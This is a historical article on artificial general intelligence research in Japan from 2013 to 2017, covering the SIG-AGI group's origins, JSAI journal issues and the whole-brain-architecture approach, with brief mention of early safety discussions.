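# Artificial General Intelligence Research in Japan and Its Early Safety Discussions, 2013 to 2017

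## What artificial general intelligence meant, and where Japanese AI research stood before 2013

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence designed to learn many skills and solve problems its designers did not foresee. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a fixed set of tasks. Between 2013 and 2017, a small group of researchers in Japan made AGI a recognised research subject there again. They ran a reading group and open seminars, edited journal issues, set up a company laboratory and a non-profit organisation, and held hackathons. Some of them began to ask whether AGI could be dangerous and how people might keep control of it.

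### Narrow and general systems

*Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a Future of Life Institute interview with Hiroshi Yamakawa, a central figure in the Japanese group, gives the example of separate programs that search the internet, drive a car, and play a video game. None of these programs can do all three jobs, but a single AGI could, and it could also learn a job its builders never had in mind.

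The last part matters more than the number of jobs. An engineer could combine the three programs and add a switch that picks the right one for each request. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government research funder, calls this the "big switch statement" in its survey of information science, *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 情報科学技術分野（2015年）* (2015), and counts it as AGI only in a loose sense. The survey's own definition requires flexible adaptation to tasks the designers had not anticipated. *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014) similarly describes a general system as one that people design to acquire skills rather than to solve particular problems.

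This makes generality hard to measure. Researchers want a fixed test to compare systems, but a narrow system built for that test has the advantage. JST mentions one way around this problem, which is to have systems compete at games whose details the organisers keep secret until the evaluation.

JST argued on grounds of cost that a general system was worth having, even if a specialised one could always beat it at any given task. It gave the example of keyboards laid out specially for Japanese word processing, which nobody now buys because the ordinary keyboard is good enough and serves everything else too. JST argued that AGI would likewise become shared infrastructure, much like an operating system, and that a country that fell behind in it would be at a disadvantage in every field that uses intelligent software. The argument assumes that the general system would be good enough, which the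 keyboard example does not show.

The Japanese discussion also used two other terms, singularity and superintelligence. The singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than people begin to drive technical progress themselves. Superintelligence is intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. JST gave the usual reasoning that connects AGI to both. Many narrow systems already outperform people at their own tasks, and they mainly lack flexibility across tasks. A machine that gained this flexibility would therefore exceed the human level almost as soon as it reached it. People could then use it to design a better machine, which could design a better one again, far faster than biological evolution or human research could. The first step, from flexibility to superhuman ability, is the weakest, because a flexible machine would not necessarily inherit the abilities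 of separate programs that win at chess and at quiz questions.

### Why AI research turned to narrow systems

The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence. Arakawa and colleagues describe two traditions that each failed to achieve it. Researchers in the first tried to build intelligence out of symbols and rules, as in Soar, an early cognitive architecture (a design that specifies which components an intelligent agent has and how they work together). Before acting, a symbolic system has to pick out the relevant facts from everything it knows, which can take impractically long (the frame problem). Human categories were also hard to define logically, since people often judge membership by closeness to a typical example. And the symbolic approach didn't explain how a machine would acquire its knowledge. Connectionists, who work with networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons,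 had a better account of learning but trouble with logic and language. Because they saw no route to general intelligence, most researchers moved to systems that behave intelligently in one setting.

In the 1980s companies took up expert systems, programs that reason from rules written by human specialists. Specialists can write down only part of what they know, and someone has to keep the rules up to date, so these programs work only within limits their designers can manage. According to JST, the field began to split in the same decade into areas such as speech, language and vision, and then into single tasks such as face recognition and machine translation. The split rested on the assumptions that single tasks offered hope of practical use and that someone could later join the solutions into a full intelligence. The first assumption turned out more or less right, but JST saw no prospect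 of the second coming true.

Researchers outside Japan revived the goal of general intelligence under a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Arakawa and colleagues date the revival from a 2006 collection of papers, *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, and from an international AGI conference that has met every year since 2008. They credit faster computers and progress in neuroscience, learning theory and robotics. JST estimates that Japanese researchers gave only about 1% of the presentations at the conference, compared with roughly 40% from the United States, half from Europe and 7% from Australia.

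### The Fifth Generation project

Japan had once been far more prominent in AI. In the 1982 fiscal year, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project and founded an institute, ICOT, to run it. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer for what its planners called knowledge information processing. Programmers would state facts and rules in formal logic, and many processors working in parallel would derive the consequences. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. A slide in *人工知能の未来*, by the University of Tokyo researcher Yutaka Matsuo, gives 57 billion yen, which is probably less exact. The engineers built five models of their "parallel inference machine". The largest had 512 processors,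 according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

The project ended with the 1992 fiscal year. *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993) is the official final evaluation, written by 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会. Its judgement was favourable, as might be expected from a government committee whose job was to promote the work. The committee reported that the machines made more than 150 million logical inferences a second, against a goal of 100 million. A theorem prover running on them solved part of an open problem in group theory, and a legal reasoning program suggested how statutes and precedents might apply to a new case.

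According to the same evaluation, the original plan had included speech and images, but partway through, the researchers found that handling these as knowledge would take an enormous store of background information, and they narrowed the work to language and logic. People had also expected practical knowledge systems within a fairly short time. By 1993 the committee had concluded that such systems worked only within a restricted scope, and that general-purpose ones would require more mature foundations. It considered "full-scale" artificial intelligence to be beyond what the project had achieved, and listed pattern recognition and learning among the subjects that still needed work.

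Outsiders' assessments of the project differed. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the computer scientist Philip Treleaven most admired how Japan had gathered its leading experts and built a consensus on the project's direction. According to a less favorable American account on a San José State University website, the industry changed so quickly that a path that looked wise in 1982 was at odds with it by 1992. Both accounts can be right, because the engineers met their targets but the market had moved in a different direction.

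Two decades later, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main learned society for AI, reviewed the project in its journal. The March issue, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2* (2014), carried a special feature on the Fifth Generation and the future of AI, edited by Matsuo, Satoshi Kurihara and Yamakawa. Contributors discussed the project in relation to language processing, knowledge representation, machine learning and the web. Koichi Furukawa wrote about its management, Kôiti Hasida contributed "Twenty-Year Afterthoughts on ICOT", and Takahira Yamaguchi asked what future AI projects should do in light of the reviews. No title in the feature mentions general intelligence, but two months later Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise edited an issue on AGI, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3* (2014).

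### Did the project make general intelligence an awkward goal?

There is little evidence that the Fifth Generation project embarrassed Japanese researchers into giving up grand ambitions until the AGI group voiced them again.

The closest thing to a first-hand account is a slide in Yamakawa (2017), *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ*. Yamakawa recalls dreaming in the 1990s of building a general intelligence that worked by learning alone, and adds that basic research of this sort was impossible in the 2000s, but doesn't say why. JST suggests the reason was money, reporting that investment in basic research fell after the turn of the century and left few researchers under 45. JST credited the Fifth Generation and a successor project with training the large group of AI researchers who were then between 50 and 65. However, JST was arguing for new government funding in that chapter, so it had a motive to present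 old funding as well spent.

According to the introduction to Acaric's *From the Winter Age of AI, to the Frontier*, an interview with a researcher named Matsubara, it was once taboo in Japan even to aspire to AI research. That taboo applied to AI as a whole. JST also describes a prejudice against games. For years, Japanese researchers who used shogi or Go as a test problem were shut out because colleagues thought play was an improper subject for science. JST's account of AGI describes no comparable prejudice.

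Contemporaries may not have seen the Fifth Generation project as a test of general intelligence. The journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran an article titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* (1996). If that was a fair question, the project's outcome was a poor reason to give up on AGI. Researchers also retreated to narrow systems in countries that had no Fifth Generation project, for the technical reasons above. Some Japanese researchers may well have become more modest in their aims because of ICOT, but nobody seems to have documented it.

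### The third AI boom

Interest in AI was rising again by 2013. The slides for *人の暮らしに関わるAI* (*AI Involved in Everyday Life*), a talk by Yamaguchi (2013), then JSAI's president, list a first AI boom from 1960, a winter from 1970, a second boom from 1980 with national projects and start-ups, and another winter from 1995. They label the period from 2010 a "third AI boom", with a question mark. As signs of rising interest, the talk's abstract mentions the quiz victory of IBM's Watson, voice assistants on smartphones, and a Japanese project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. Journalists had been asking for interviews almost every month. By 2015, JST was referring to the third AI boom without a question mark.

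Yamaguchi described the systems behind the boom as specialised (narrow) but powerful. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, gave AGI researchers their opportunity. In a yearly contest to label photographs, the winning error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 16% in 2012, when a team first used the method, and to 6.7% in 2014; JST gives 5.1% for a trained person. These networks learned which features of an image mattered, whereas human experts had previously chosen them. This eased the old problem of having to write knowledge down by hand, though so far mostly for perception, and for one kind of data at a time. Yamakawa (2016), in *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために*, treated AGI as an old line of research that deep learning had greatly advanced.

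### An English vocabulary, and a question of origins

The English vocabulary of AI safety was forming in the same years. Philosophers already used "existential risk" to mean a risk that threatens the survival of humanity. In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals harmful to them and be very hard to stop. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. "Value alignment", the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, spread more gradually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote of "aligning" superintelligence in its late 2014 research agenda, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley formulated the value alignment problem mathematically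 in 2016. By January 2017 "value alignment" was the title of one of the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that the Future of Life Institute drew up with researchers.

The Japanese AGI group was therefore at work before most of these words were in circulation. Arakawa and colleagues' overview at JSAI's 2014 conference covers obstacles, approaches and forecasts, but not danger or control. It does cite Oxford research, namely a 2008 roadmap for emulating the brain that Bostrom co-wrote and a study of how badly experts predict AI, so the group was reading work from Oxford before the warnings began to arrive from there. By August 2015, Dentsu-ho, an advertising company's magazine, could assume that its readers remembered Stephen Hawking's and Bill Gates's warnings when it interviewed Yamakawa for *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* (2015). A year later, 公文 and 羽木 (2016) published *AIをどう見るか*, an analysis for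 the policy institute NIRA based on translated answers to an English-language questionnaire about thinking machines.

Japanese researchers may have developed their ideas about danger and control themselves, or adopted them from abroad along with the terminology. Dates can settle only part of this question, because most of the Japanese writing on the subject comes after the summer of 2014. Better evidence of independent thinking would be an argument with no English counterpart, or one drawn from another source, such as Japanese engineering practice.

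## How a reading group became an official research group of JSAI

The Japanese AGI group began as a reading group in July 2013, when some JSAI members met in Tokyo to read *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2006 collection that had marked the field's revival abroad. They continued to meet every month. Yamakawa had attended the field's annual conference in Oxford in 2012, and according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), that trip prompted him to start AGI activities in Japan.

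Ben Goertzel, one of the book's two editors, came to the second meeting. A member at Hokkaido University, probably the language researcher Rafal Rzepka, had arranged the visit. In a short blog post, *AGI Japan Meeting No 2* (2013), the member wrote that he had wanted to surprise the others, and that such surprises are unusual in Japan.

The fullest account of the group's first year is Naoya Arakawa's blog post *AGI in Japan, 2014* (2014), which he wrote in English that July. He reported that the group had about 20 members. By then the members were turning to articles on cognitive architectures, and they hoped to produce a book of their own. They thought of themselves as a special interest group, though JSAI had not yet recognised them as one.

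### The editors and the May 2014 issue

The group was small, but some of its members and friends helped run JSAI. Matsuo had been editor-in-chief of the society's journal since 2012. In a slide about his career, he says that he was the youngest person ever to hold the post and that his appointment broke sharply with custom. He and Satoshi Kurihara introduced the relaunched journal, which had a new name and cover design, in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 1 (Jan. 2014)* (2014). Two months later, Yamakawa joined them in introducing the feature on the Fifth Generation project.

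Kurihara then succeeded Matsuo as editor-in-chief. Yamakawa became his deputy, and Ichise was a senior member of the editorial committee, according to JSAI's *2015 年定時社員総会(第 30 回)* (2015), the papers for its general meeting that year. Kurihara's greeting as editor-in-chief appeared in July 2014, so the May issue on AGI probably came out under Matsuo. Matsuo was sympathetic to the subject. In 2013 he, Yamakawa and Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at a national laboratory, had founded a separate study group on building AGI based on the brain's architecture.

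The society printed 3,570 copies of the May issue. Yamakawa and Ichise, its guest editors, wrote the introduction to the AGI feature. Goertzel's overview of the concept, the state of the art and the prospects followed in Japanese translation.

The next article was *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2014), a roadmap first published in an American magazine in 2012. Seven Japan-based researchers, including Yamakawa, Ichise and Rzepka, translated it. The roadmap uses the development of a human child as a guide to the abilities a general system should acquire. It looks for tasks and environments in which researchers could test those abilities, and proposes seven scenarios as milestones. Spreading the evaluation over many situations makes it harder for a narrow system to do well by specialising in the test.

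Arakawa and Rzepka reported on the 2013 AGI conference. Ryota Kobayashi and Akiko Aizawa introduced AIXI, the German researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish a calculation over infinitely many programs, but it is useful as a precise standard of perfect generality.

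The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda wrote about 2045, the year he expected computers to surpass people. Hitoshi Matsubara, who became JSAI's president that June, described his expectations of AGI. Yamakawa and Ichise closed the feature with a report on the reading group.

Four of the seven articles after the introduction brought in work from abroad: two translations, a conference report and an explanation of Hutter's theory. Judging by JSAI's table of contents, none of the Japanese contributors presented a new system or experiment. The feature introduced the society's members to AGI and its proponents' views, which was worth doing because the subject was unfamiliar. JSAI even misprinted the abbreviation as "AIG" when listing the feature in its annual report. The journal followed up in September with a guide to further reading on AGI.

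### The 2014 session and survey

Also in May, 1,005 people attended JSAI's annual convention in Matsuyama. The programme had 28 organised sessions, each put together by members around a theme, and one of them, in two parts, was on AGI. In *AGI in Japan, 2014*, Arakawa estimated its audience at more than 50 and wrote that the convention had 14 tracks. If all the participants had been at talks at once, an even split would have put about 70 in each room, so the AGI session drew a fairly ordinary audience.

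Arakawa and colleagues opened the session with their survey of the field. They defined AGI as a system designed to acquire skills and listed four obstacles to building one.

One was the frame problem, the difficulty of finding the relevant facts in time, though they were unsure whether it affected only systems built from symbols. A system that worked by association might avoid the problem by retrieving the most relevant information first.

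Another was symbol grounding, the problem of how a symbol comes to mean something in the real world. A robot has to connect readings from its cameras and other sensors to words whose sounds have no natural link to the things they name.

They were less certain how to classify language. If the psychologist Steven Pinker is right that evolution built language into the brain, it could be one specialised skill among others. But language is closely tied to logic, so if logic is a general ability, there is reason to think language is one too. The particular difficulty for networks was producing endless new sentences from a limited set of rules.

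The remaining obstacle was imagination, by which they meant the ability to represent situations that are not present, such as the past, the future or another person's point of view. People need imagination to understand what others are thinking, so a machine without it would also lack social intelligence, but the survey does not propose a method for giving machines this ability.

Arakawa and colleagues then described six lines of research. Most of the older work was on cognitive architectures, such as Soar and Goertzel's own project, OpenCog. Planning was a recurring difficulty for these architectures. A system that works out every step in advance puts a lot of effort into a plan that fails as soon as circumstances change. Some designers therefore had their systems commit to an abstract intention and fill in the details when needed.

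Within machine learning, the authors called the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning one of the hottest areas, and cited a 2013 paper by the London company DeepMind on a program that learned to play Atari video games. In reinforcement learning, a system discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The other four approaches were robotics, brain imitation, language research, and the universal theory behind AIXI.

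They doubted that the Turing test could measure progress. A program passes it by convincing people in a text conversation that it is human, which rewards deception and doesn't test anything that requires a body. For machines with bodies, a better model seemed to be RoboCup@Home, a contest in which robots do complicated household tasks and interact with people.

They were more careful about dates than many writers on AGI. They summarised the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument that the singularity was near because information technology improves exponentially, neuroscience had become a branch of information technology, and scientists already understood the uniform structure of the cortex. They pointed out that he gave no concrete recipe for building AGI. In surveys between 2009 and 2011, experts expected AGI within a few decades, but experts had been making the same prediction for decades.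 They wrote that anyone who wanted to make a better forecast should list the mental functions that AGI requires and the methods available for each, and then see what was missing, but they did not attempt this themselves.

The survey ends with an invitation to roboticists. The reasoning was that a body would help with grounding and language, and that a robot could develop through experience as an infant does. Japan already had strong research groups in this area. Some built robots to study how children's minds develop, and others worked on "symbol emergence", in which a robot forms its own categories from what it sees, hears and touches, then attaches words to them. At the same convention, JSAI gave one of its 22 presentation awards to a paper on a robot that formed concepts in this way. If roboticists joined, the AGI group would gain working machines and researchers with established reputations,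 though the roboticists had less obvious need of the AGI group.

### What a special interest group is

JSAI organises much of its work between conventions through special interest groups, each of which holds small meetings on one area of research. By May 2026 it had 31, according to its web page *Special interest groups* (2016), which it keeps up to date. JSAI divides the groups into three types. Type 1 groups cover a specific field and distribute the papers from their meetings in print or electronically. Type 2 groups run themselves, so their organisers can respond quickly when research moves fast. Type 3 groups have a particular goal and a time limit.

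SIG-AGI, the AGI group, has Type 2 status. This gives it a name within the society and a place at the joint conference where many of the groups meet each year. It also makes the group's papers eligible for JSAI's research award, which goes to about 5% of the papers from all the groups. The papers appear in a JSAI series on J-STAGE, a national platform for academic journals, but sometimes late. Those from the February 2020 meeting went online in September 2021, according to the listing in JSAI's *The 14th SIG-AGI* (2020).

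JSAI controls Type 1 groups more closely. In its instructions for their authors, it sets a normal limit of six pages and charges 2,200 yen for each extra page. Under a rule the JSAI board adopted in July 2017, authors in Type 1 groups transfer the copyright in their papers to the society, while authors in Type 2 and Type 3 groups keep the copyright and allow the society to use their work.

Type 2 status allowed the AGI group to organise under JSAI's name. JSAI's description of the status does not promise salaries, a laboratory or research grants. Papers in the series do not count as refereed journal articles, since J-STAGE classes them as research or technical reports.

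### The founding symposium and the first workshop

The society recognised the group in September 2015. On the 30th, the group's founders held a free symposium, lasting under two hours, at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, where Ichise worked. In the announcement, SIG-AGI (2015) wrote that AGI research was growing in Europe and America, that people had long thought the goal too difficult, and that deep learning had changed the outlook. It also described the field as having high investment value, which is unusual in an invitation to an academic meeting and suggests that the organisers hoped for money as well as members.

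Yamakawa opened the meeting as the group's chair. Goertzel, by then president of the international AGI Society, spoke for an hour about whether a general intelligence needs a body, and compared physical robots to simulated bodies in virtual worlds. The 2014 survey had included an appeal to roboticists on the same question. Ichise described the state of AGI research in 15 minutes, and the audience had another 15 minutes for discussion.

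JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.1 (jan. 2016)* (2016) carried a report on the event by Fumito Nitto, apparently the Dentsu employee who covered AI for the advertising company's magazine. The same issue had a long feature on symbol emergence in robotics, with different editors. The roboticists were doing well in the society, but separately from the AGI researchers.

The first workshop followed in December, with twelve papers, four of which concerned society. Among these, *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design* (Sakurai, 2015) is about the loss of jobs, and *汎用人工知能* (Ema, 2015) is about involving people outside AI research from an early stage.

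The technical papers varied in how closely they related to generality. In *一般事前知識についての考察*, Yamakawa (2015) asked what a general learner should assume before it sees any data. A narrow system's starting assumptions need only suit its one task, but the designers of a general system don't know what tasks it will meet, so its assumptions have to hold for all of them. Yamakawa looked for such assumptions in information theory and in the constraints of the physical world, which apply to any task a machine might carry out there. Another paper proposed using a standard psychological model of human mental abilities to compare cognitive architectures, since the field had no agreed way to compare them. One team, however, presented a system for recognising Japanese sign language from video. That is narrow AI, and its inclusion suggests that the organisers did not apply their definition strictly when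 choosing papers.

### How legitimate had AGI become?

Goertzel said in Tokyo the day before the symposium that people had thought him a bit odd for discussing human-level AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Dentsu-ho reported that he now thought AGI was gaining formal recognition as an academic field. This was partly true in Japan.

Official recognition is the clearest evidence of a change of mind at JSAI, although it was not very hard to get. JSAI was growing quickly and adding groups. Its membership had shrunk by about 2% a year after the 2008 financial crisis, then rose by 4% in fiscal 2013 and 10% in fiscal 2014. The January 2016 issue that reported on the AGI symposium also reported on new groups for web science and medical AI. According to JSAI's meeting papers, Yamakawa was still the board member responsible for special interest groups at the end of March 2015, and he chaired the committee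 that ran them. There is no sign that he bent any rules. But JSAI knew the people making the proposal well, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of a change of mind than if the proposal had come from strangers.

The same caution applies to the journal, because friends of the AGI issue's guest editors ran it. Invitations from other societies are better evidence. The pattern recognition group of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE) scheduled an invited talk on AGI by Yamakawa in October 2015, a week after the symposium, according to IEICE's *パターン認識・メディア理解研究会（PRMU）* (2015). A year later, Yamakawa wrote the article on AI's "hot topics" for a joint feature by JSAI and the Information Processing Society of Japan, and presented AGI as one direction the field might take after deep learning.

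Attendance was respectable by JSAI's standards. In fiscal 2014, its 13 existing Type 2 groups drew 1,121 people to 33 meetings, an average of 34 per meeting, with a range of 11 to 81. The reading group's 20 or so members would have made a small but normal meeting, and the 50 people at the convention a well-attended one. AGI could qualify as a subject without being popular with most of the society's 2,707 regular members.

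In July 2014 Arakawa wrote in *AGI in Japan, 2014* that AGI research in Japan was still a grass-roots activity with no major funding from the government or large companies. He described himself as a freelancer in that year's survey, and Yamakawa was then at Fujitsu's research laboratories. By the founding symposium both worked at a new AI laboratory belonging to Dwango, an internet media company. Ichise was at a public research institute, and the fourth officer, Satoru Shimada, was at ZMP, a robotics company. Two of the four therefore had jobs in which they could work on AGI, but Dwango had created those jobs before JSAI recognised the group. None of the four held a university chair from which to train students in the subject.

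By 2015, a Japanese researcher could give a talk on AGI at a learned society without having to justify the topic. Making a career of it was much harder, and remained so. In his August 2021 slides, *報酬最大化原理にもとづく脳型ＡＧＩアーキテクチャの構想*, Ichisugi (2021) noted that few researchers were still working on AGI and concluded that the field needed a demonstration that would show at a glance that AGI was feasible.

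### The group since then

SIG-AGI has met about three times a year since its first workshop, which is normal for a JSAI group. It held its 32nd meeting on 19 March 2026 at the Institute of Science Tokyo and online. The programme (SIG-AGI, 2026) lists an invited talk by Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the tension between truth and human norms in language models. Six other talks followed, including one on a system that trains job seekers for interviews and one on certifying AGI, so the group still defines its subject broadly. Yamakawa is still chair, and Arakawa and Shimada are still officers. Rzepka now has Ichise's old position.

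The August programme focused more on superintelligence and its control. Of the eight papers in JSAI's *第33回汎用人工知能研究会* (2026), one reviewed how AI systems might improve themselves, and another discussed how humanity could keep its place among societies of AIs. In a third, Yamakawa proposed a way to justify safety measures when nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe. He looks for actions that would do no harm in any of the futures considered and some good in at least one, so people can agree to take them without first agreeing on the odds.

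## The technical case for building general intelligence from the brain's architecture

The AGI group had to explain why it should now be possible to build general intelligence when two traditions had failed to do so. Yamakawa began with Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It holds that computers easily do things adults find hard, such as logic and arithmetic, but do poorly at things small children do without thinking, such as recognising a cup and picking it up.

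In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Full Transcript*, 2017), Yamakawa attributed the paradox to the limits of what programmers can explain. People can write down the rules of logic, so they can program them. Nobody can say exactly how they recognise a cup, so a machine has to learn it from examples, which machines did badly before deep learning. He called the first kind of ability "adult" AI and the second "child" AI. Adult AI had been improving since the 1950s, but progress on child AI required computers fast enough to train large networks on large amounts of data.

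In his 2016 article, Yamakawa wrote that the two had begun to merge in about 2015, and explained why this mattered for generality. Deep learning works well when there is plenty of data for the task. As a system takes on more kinds of task, it has less data for each and often can't stop to collect more, so it has to reason from what it has already learned. But a network stores its knowledge as patterns of numbers, whereas traditional reasoning programs work on symbols. Engineers could translate the patterns into symbols first, or reason with the patterns directly, as the program Word2Vec does when it completes analogies between words. Yamakawa suspected that the human brain combines the two methods.

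He was optimistic about the remaining work. In 2017 he told the Future of Life Institute that deep learning could partly explain about half of the neocortex's functions. Supposing for the sake of argument that a third of the whole job was done, he said researchers would eventually reach 100% if they kept solving one problem after another. But his main examples of success were in recognising images and speech, while Moravec's paradox is also about movement. He gave no reason to expect the remaining two-thirds to be as easy as the first.

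### A learning machine for each region

Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Matsuo proposed using the brain as the plan for joining the parts, which they called whole brain architecture (WBA). In *Brain-inspired Computing Architecture (BriCA)*, a 2015 report on software for this purpose, Itaya, Takahashi and colleagues described WBA as implementing brain regions with machine-learning algorithms and connecting them according to the brain's architecture.

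Software designers usually start from a purpose, divide it into functions and write a component for each. Mizutani, Ueno and colleagues, in *Whole brain architecture development based on connectomes* (2017), pointed out that this doesn't work for a general system, which has no fixed purpose to divide. The brain is the only general intelligence known to exist, and it already has distinct parts. They also thought that researchers could agree more easily on the brain as a common design than on an architecture one of them had invented.

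Ichisugi (2014) gave a two-page account of those parts in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, presented at the same JSAI convention as Arakawa and colleagues' survey. He had worked on programming languages before he took up computational neuroscience in 2005. He thought researchers already had incomplete computational models of all the main organs involved in intelligence, but still had to find out how the organs work together.

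The most important organ is the neocortex, a sheet about 2 millimetres thick on the brain's surface. Anatomists divide it into about 50 areas, and Ichisugi found it remarkable that a network of so few areas could see, plan, control movement and understand language. He thought one principle, that the neocortex is a Bayesian network, might explain all of these abilities.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with probabilities that let a computer work back from an effect to its likely causes. In slides from March 2013, Ichisugi used the example of a lawn that may be wet because of rain or a sprinkler. With his probabilities, seeing wet grass raises the chance that the sprinkler is on from 20% to 63%, and the chance of rain from 2% to 6%. If the sky is also cloudy, the chance of rain rises to 17% and the chance that the sprinkler is on falls to 58%. Vision poses a similar problem,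 because the eye receives a flat image and the brain has to infer which objects produced it, often with help from context.

Ichisugi listed several resemblances between these networks and the neocortex. In both, signals travel up and down between levels, each part exchanges information only locally, and a connection strengthens when the units at its two ends are active together.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as the reinforcement learner and make the decisions. The hippocampus is an associative memory, which can recall a whole pattern from part of it. Ichisugi compared the basal ganglia to a computer's processor and the hippocampus to its memory, and suggested that the brain may handle so many tasks because it has both. The neocortex learns, without a teacher, to represent the world that the other two deal with.

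Ichisugi's *大脳皮質と Deep Learning*, slides for a January 2014 seminar, shows how a simple task might pass through these parts. A hungry person has bread within reach. At the top of the hierarchy, the anterior cingulate cortex, which receives signals about emotion and pain, combines the hunger with the sight of the bread and produces a motive to eat it. The prefrontal cortex turns the motive into a plan to reach for the object, bring it to the mouth and put it in. The premotor areas use a step of the plan and the object's position to select where to move the hand. The primary motor cortex then sets the force of the muscles.

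Each level pairs a situation with an action, and the action becomes part of the situation for the level below. In Ichisugi's model, the connections from the neocortex to the basal ganglia learn how valuable each pair is. He labelled the scheme as his own opinion.

### No unknown principle, but a lot of built-in knowledge

Ichisugi thought that computers and brains had a roughly similar layout, but in 2014 computers performed far worse. Many people explained the gap by supposing that the brain uses an undiscovered principle. He called this the "unknown principle hypothesis" and compared it to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a special force. He argued against it on the grounds that the successful models in computational neuroscience had all been ordinary information processing that a computer can reproduce. He considered chaos-based models a possible exception, since digital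 computers reproduce them inefficiently, but he doubted that AGI needed chaos.

This record is weaker evidence than Ichisugi suggested. Researchers build models from methods they already understand, so successful models would look ordinary even if the brain also did something else. Still, he was right that the lack of a complete model doesn't prove that an unknown principle exists, and anyone who believes in one ought to be able to name a mental function that ordinary models can't produce.

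Ichisugi also denied that the brain was too large to simulate. In the 2013 slides, he multiplied 10 billion neurons in the neocortex by 1,000 connections each and 100 operations a second. That gives 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about what a top supercomputer could do in 2008. Elsewhere in the slides he put the number of connections at 100 trillion, which would make the result ten times larger, but the fastest supercomputers had passed that level too by 2013.

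Ichisugi's own explanation for the brain's performance was that it has a lot of knowledge before it starts to learn. He based this on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no method of search or learning does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does well on some problems must therefore do worse on others, and it succeeds when its assumptions fit the problems it is applied to. Ichisugi argued that evolution had fitted the brain's assumptions to the real world over a very long time. He stressed that this makes the brain a specialised system, suited to an environment that is varied but not infinitely so, and unable to adapt to every environment.

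Some assumptions about the world apply to almost everything. For example, small changes in a cause usually produce small changes in its effects, and only a few of the many possible causes are at work at any one time. Ichisugi took a list of ten such assumptions from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and expected them to form the core of a future AGI.

Other knowledge belongs to particular areas of the neocortex. In the visual pathway that tracks location, one area records where an object is relative to the retina, another relative to the body, and another relative to the surroundings. An engineer who knew this could set up a network to learn the conversions between these frames of reference, instead of hoping it would learn them without guidance.

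The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but not how many it needs or that the brain is the best place to look for them. There was also evidence against the case for using the brain's architecture. As Yamakawa observed in 2016, growth in computing power and data had made machine learning depend less on knowledge designers put in and more on knowledge systems acquired from data.

Ichisugi held to his view in his 2021 slides. He wrote that researchers had not yet achieved AGI because their systems were not specialised enough for the tasks people do well, and that an AGI could not acquire its knowledge through computing power alone. He said it would need built-in knowledge and knowledge passed on by others. Language models, which learn from human writing, fit his point about knowledge passed on by others better than the rest of his argument.

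### A rough map of the brain

WBA researchers use the brain as a rough guide and depart from it when something else works better. Whole brain emulation, by contrast, means copying a brain in enough detail that the copy works as the original does. Ichisugi compared the WBA approach to designing a good aeroplane with hints from birds. In his January 2014 slides he also warned that carelessly imitating the brain probably wouldn't perform well.

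Emulation needs knowledge that nobody has yet. In slides for a February 2023 seminar, Ichisugi wrote that an emulation built only from findings about the brain's small-scale workings was a long way off, because so much about those workings was still unclear. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, reported in December 2025 that researchers had complete wiring diagrams for animals such as the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and that the main difficulty had moved from collecting data to building and checking working models.

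Mizutani and colleagues worked with a much coarser diagram. They selected 104 regions from a public mouse brain atlas based on experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into one region and followed it to others. They used these data to calculate how strongly each region connects to every other region. They also estimated which connections within the neocortex run up the hierarchy and which run down, because a deep network needs a direction for passing information.

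The researchers then designed a test with a simulated mouse in a Y-shaped maze. Before the fork, the mouse crosses a floor with one of two textures, and the texture indicates which arm contains the reward. A wall hides the reward from view. The mouse sees through a camera of 227 by 227 pixels and senses the floor through another of 10 by 10 pixels at its feet. A convolutional network, a type of deep network often used for images, stands in for the visual and touch areas and turns the camera pictures into a list of features. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, stands in for the basal ganglia. It uses the features to choose whether to turn left, turn right or go forward, and revises its estimates after each attempt.

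The paper does not report how well the mouse did. The test did not include a hippocampus and needed little from the map of 104 brain regions. DeepMind's Atari program had already combined deep learning with reinforcement learning without such a map.

### The open seminars and the non-profit

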